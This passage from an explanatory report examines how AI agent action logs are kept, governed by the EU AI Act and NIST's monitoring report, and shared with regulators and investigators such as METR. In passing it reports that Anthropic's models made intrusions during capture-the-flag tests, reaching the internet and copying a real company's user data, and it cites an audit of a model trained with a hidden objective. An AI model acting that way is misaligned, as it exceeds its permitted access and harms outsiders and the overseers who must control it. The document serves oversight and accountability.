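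Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption's effect on agents is hard to predict because a developer may change an agent's model, instructions or tools several times a year, and the amendment contains no test for when such a change is significant.

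### Would the required log be enough for a replay?

Article 12 requires a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", but it doesn't list the prompts, tool results or version numbers that a replay needs. A provider could argue that times, tool names and error codes are enough. A regulator could reply that nobody can identify a risk in a hiring agent without seeing which CV the agent read. The article doesn't apply yet, so courts haven't had a chance to settle this.

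The Act sets minimum log fields only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. The log must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. These fields help to investigate a false match but are much less useful for a missed one, because they don't include inputs that produced no match. If a new software version began to overlook people, a log with only these fields would contain fewer matches and none of the images needed to find out why.

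*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* reads Article 12 more strictly. It argues that even a log with inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions and errors falls short when people and AI share high-risk work, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible for what, or from oversight that nobody exercised. The example of the employee who approves one refund and gets two supports part of this argument, since the tool calls alone can't show what the employee meant to approve. But this is an interpretation of the law, and a company could reject it and record less.

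Technical standards would normally fill such gaps. A company that follows a harmonised standard, a detailed specification that the EU has officially recognised, is presumed to comply with the law. The EU cited delays to the standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, was in draft in 2025. OpenTelemetry's conventions offer a common format in the meantime, but they are unfinished, make recording content optional and were not written to satisfy the Act. A company that designs a hiring agent's log before the standards are ready would be safer recording the full input and restricting who can read it, because it can delete surplus data later but can't recreate missing data.

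### Agents outside the rules

The shop's refund agent is outside the high-risk rules because refunding customers is not one of the listed purposes. General office assistants are outside them for the same reason, as are coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code in ordinary use. The rules apply according to intended purpose, so the same model and scaffold would be covered if a company sold them for screening job applicants. A customer that repurposes a general agent for such work can become the provider and take on the provider's duties.

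The Act's categories therefore don't depend on what an agent can do. The Act may impose no logging duty for an agent that can delete a company's database, but it imposes several for one that only ranks CVs. Capture-the-flag exercises are not a listed purpose either, so the high-risk rules would not have required Anthropic to keep the transcripts in which it found its models' intrusions. The Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to document and report serious incidents, but that duty sets no retention period for an agent's action logs.

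The July amendment lists "Agentic AI" under emerging technologies that no other code covers. The list helps define which systems an assessment body is competent to check.

### The gaps that NIST recorded

The United States has no equivalent of Article 12 for AI agents in general. NIST's March 2026 report on monitoring deployed AI (NIST AI 800-4) is sometimes useful as a checklist but contains no requirements. The agency's summary, *New Report*, describes the report's aim as documenting problems to encourage research.

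Rao and colleagues held three workshops in 2025, with participants from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. They also reviewed research, starting with 23 papers and following citations and participants' suggestions until they had 87. Two reviewers sorted the workshop comments by subject, and excerpts from the papers went into the same six categories of monitoring. The questions below follow the report; the examples apply them to the shop:

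| Category | Question | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of refunds with the right amount |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Timeouts from the payment service |
| Human factors | Is the system clear to people, and is its output good? | Whether staff read a refund before approving it |
| Security | Can people attack or misuse it? | Customers who trick the agent into paying |
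| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Whether the shop deletes data on time |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether some groups of customers get worse treatment |

The report places logging under operational monitoring, which is difficult mainly because an AI system's parts run on many machines. Messages between them take time, so no one can record every agent's state at the same instant. For example, a shop's log might show a refund as pending when the payment service has already paid it.

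Participants wanted agreed baselines for measuring drift, a gradual change in a system's inputs or performance, and agreed thresholds for acting on it. They also lacked correct answers to compare with the system's outputs. Such answers often arrive late, cost a lot or never arrive. The shop, for example, might not learn of a double refund until it reconciles its accounts at the end of the month. One participant asked how to monitor drift when developers act quickly on what the monitor finds. Each repair changes the system and makes the old baseline less useful.

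The report also describes information sharing as immature. Participants didn't know where to report odd model behaviour, as opposed to a security flaw. Public databases of AI incidents each use their own criteria and depend heavily on news coverage, and no central body receives reports. Companies have little incentive to share failures that would embarrass them.

The report is good evidence that practitioners encounter these problems, but it can't be used to estimate how common each one is. The participants were interested enough in monitoring to attend, and the number of comments on a subject reflects what they wanted to discuss. Both the workshops and the papers gave relatively little attention to operational and compliance monitoring, the two categories closest to log-keeping.

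### What a full log gives away

A log detailed enough for resampling contains whatever the model read. For the shop, that includes names, addresses and purchases, and perhaps a customer's explanation that she missed the return deadline because she was in hospital. If a tool printed a password or an access key, the log contains that too. The approval records also show how quickly each employee clicked "approve", so a manager could use a safety log to rank staff. The AI Act requires employers to inform workers before using a high-risk system at work, but workers won't learn from that notice how a manager will use the log.

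Logs can identify people even after their names are removed. Chan and colleagues, whom Rao and colleagues cite, point out that the times and details of an agent's actions can identify its user even if the agent's identifier reveals nothing. For example, if only one customer in a village returned a wheelchair on Tuesday, a log of that return could identify them without naming them.

EU privacy law limits how long companies may keep personal data in logs. The AI Act's six-month minimum applies unless other law, "in particular" the law on personal data, provides otherwise. A company therefore can't justify keeping every conversation for years just because the AI Act sets no maximum.

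### What each privacy measure costs

Data minimisation means collecting only what a stated purpose needs. The shop could store the order number, the amount, the tool's name and any error, and discard the conversation. It would still find double refunds, and could still test whether a repaired scaffold blocks the second call. It couldn't resample, because it would no longer have the text the model read. The shop would also have to decide in advance which details matter. In the experiment with two retry keys, the wording of a label changed the model's choice, and few designers would have thought to keep that wording.

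Redaction removes or replaces personal details and leaves the rest of the text. It works best if the same customer always gets the same replacement, since otherwise readers can't tell that Monday's refund and Tuesday's went to the same person. For resampling, replacing "Maria Lopez" with another plausible name is probably better than replacing it with "[NAME]", which could make the model behave as it would in a test. If re-execution looks up stored answers by a hash of the request, the replay software has to apply the same replacements before it searches, because the redacted text has a different hash.

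Software for finding personal details also misses some. If it catches 99% of them, about 40% of long runs that each contain 50 will have at least one it missed (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), assuming the misses are independent. Some sensitive material contains no name or number to detect. Mireshghallah and colleagues, also cited in the NIST report, found that detectors mostly missed the sensitive content of sexually explicit stories that users wrote with chatbots.

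With short retention, a company records the full log but deletes it soon after. How much this matters depends on how late people discover failures. When Anthropic searched its tests in July 2026, the oldest intrusion it first found dated from April. In August it found another from January. A 30-day limit would have erased both logs, and even a six-month limit would have erased the January one before anyone looked. A company can reduce the loss by keeping flagged runs and a small random sample for longer.

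Some model developers offer business customers contracts under which the developer stores neither prompts nor answers once it has responded. The customer can still replay its agent's runs if it keeps its own log, but the developer can't. The developer's stored logs are also not a random sample of the fleet, because customers with sensitive work have the most reason to ask for such terms. Suppose these customers send 20% of the traffic and their agents fail five times as often as everyone else's. The true failure rate would then be 1.8 times the rate in the stored logs. A developer could reduce this bias by running a grader while it handles each request and keeping only the totals, though nobody could later check the grader's decisions.

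Automated review keeps the full text and lets people see only the runs that a grader flags. It preserves replayability best, since every run remains available to anyone with permission to open it, but it also leaves the most data for a thief to steal or a court to demand. If staff may never open an unflagged run, they can't measure what the grader misses. Letting them read a random sample helps with common failures, but if the grader misses 10 violations in a million runs, someone who reads 5,000 unflagged runs has only about a 5% chance of finding one. Access rules can also slow urgent work, as they did in 2025 when Anthropic's engineers were looking for the faults in its serving system.

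Deletion can also conflict with the chained hashes that protect a log from tampering. If the shop deletes a customer's entries at her request, the chain breaks just as it would after a cover-up. The shop can instead encrypt each customer's entries with a separate key and compute the hashes from the encrypted text. To erase a customer's data, it destroys her key and every copy of it. Nobody can then read the entries, but the hashes still match.

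The shop could reasonably keep full content for a few months under restricted access, and after that keep only tool calls, amounts and errors, along with any runs under investigation. It could then still count double refunds over several years, but could resample only recent ones.

### Regulators and invited investigators

Regulators have the strongest claim to read a company's logs. The July amendment gives the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, sole responsibility for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The office can order a company to give access to such a system, explain it and retain data. Its officials can inspect premises and copy records, and it can appoint independent experts to help. It may use what it collects only to enforce the Act. National bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as the right to non-discrimination,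 can obtain records through the authority that supervises the system.

The AI Office can impose a fine up to five years after an infringement, but a provider may be free to delete the relevant logs after six months. An order to retain the logs helps only if it arrives before the provider deletes them.

Independent investigators generally need the developer's permission. Anthropic agreed to let METR investigate the four intrusions with access to transcripts from outside the period in which they happened. Investigators who see only seven runs selected by the developer can learn what went wrong in those runs, but not whether the same reasoning is common elsewhere. METR can also question employees, even about confidential matters, which helps because a transcript can show, for example, that a model reached the internet, but not how the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular arose.

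The agreement proved useful before METR reported anything, because Anthropic discovered the fourth incident while assembling transcripts for METR. Having to hand over a complete set of records gives a company a reason to check that none are missing.

In an experiment cited in the NIST report, several teams tried to discover a hidden objective that researchers had given a model. Success depended heavily on seeing samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. Action logs differ from training data, but an investigator with only a developer's summary is at a similar disadvantage, as METR was when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report in October.

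The terms still leave Anthropic with considerable control. Both sides must agree to any extension beyond the first eight weeks, although Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary. Eight weeks is short for this much material. Ten people each reading 100 transcripts every working day would get through 40,000, or about 0.4% of the 9.2 million that Anthropic's first filter selected. METR would have to rely on automated searches for the rest, and if it used Anthropic's search tools, it could miss the same things they miss.

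### The case for limits

Developers have legitimate reasons to limit access. Pratt and Tanjaya, whom Rao and colleagues cite, note that a developer may be legally unable to share personal data without consent, and may have promised business customers that it won't. Logs can also contain trade secrets, working attack methods and data about outsiders. When Opus 4.7 copied user data from a real company, for example, those users had no contract with Anthropic and no reason to expect that their details would appear in its transcripts or be shared with an investigator.

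Users may object to an outside investigator reading their conversations, even one they trust. A person who describes an illness to a chatbot has agreed to at most one company's terms, and an investigator from a non-profit would be an additional reader. If people expect outsiders to read their conversations, they may also stop mentioning sensitive topics, which would make the logs less representative of what people need from an agent.

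A company can also give these same reasons when it really wants to avoid embarrassment. A workshop participant told NIST that some organisations have incentives to withhold "socially useful, but personally disfavorable information". Privacy is a much weaker objection to sharing test transcripts than to sharing customers' conversations, since most of the people in a test are fictional. Developers could therefore give investigators broad access to test transcripts, after removing credentials and any outsiders' data, and apply stricter rules to records of real use.

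### Incident reports and trusted intermediaries

For records of real use, there are several ways to give outsiders evidence without giving them everything:

| Arrangement | Who reads the raw logs | What outsiders can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Incident report | The developer | Incidents that the developer overlooked or described badly |
| Queries through an intermediary | The intermediary or its software | Failures that nobody thought to ask about |
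| Temporary access, as for METR | Selected investigators | Whatever they have no time to read, or don't receive |
| Published transcript | Anyone | Everything in the runs that stay private |

Incident reports expose the least personal data and are the easiest to require by law. US rules already require them for crashes of driverless cars. Under the AI Act, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider and then the authorities. But a report can contain only what someone noticed, and Cruise's handling of its 2023 crash shows how much can depend on what a company chooses to describe. Collecting reports centrally under common criteria would make them easier to compare but not more complete.

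A trusted intermediary is an independent organisation that holds the logs, or runs other people's queries on them, and releases only the results. US airlines already use MITRE, a non-profit, which pools their flight data and safety reports for a programme called ASIAS and publishes findings that don't identify an airline. For AI agents, an intermediary could ask several developers how often their agents repeat a payment after a timeout, and give researchers the rates without sharing any conversations. It would have to withhold very small counts, because a count of one in a narrow category can identify a customer.

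The intermediary would need to draw the samples itself and have a list of every system that produces logs. Otherwise a developer could leave out a batch by mistake, as happened in Anthropic's first search, and nobody outside the company would know. An intermediary that stored several companies' conversations in one place would also attract thieves, which is a good reason to run queries where the logs are already kept instead of collecting them.

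As a simpler first step, a developer could deposit its log's fingerprints with an outside organisation. Investigators who later gained access to the log could then check it for changes, and the fingerprints would not reveal customers' data.
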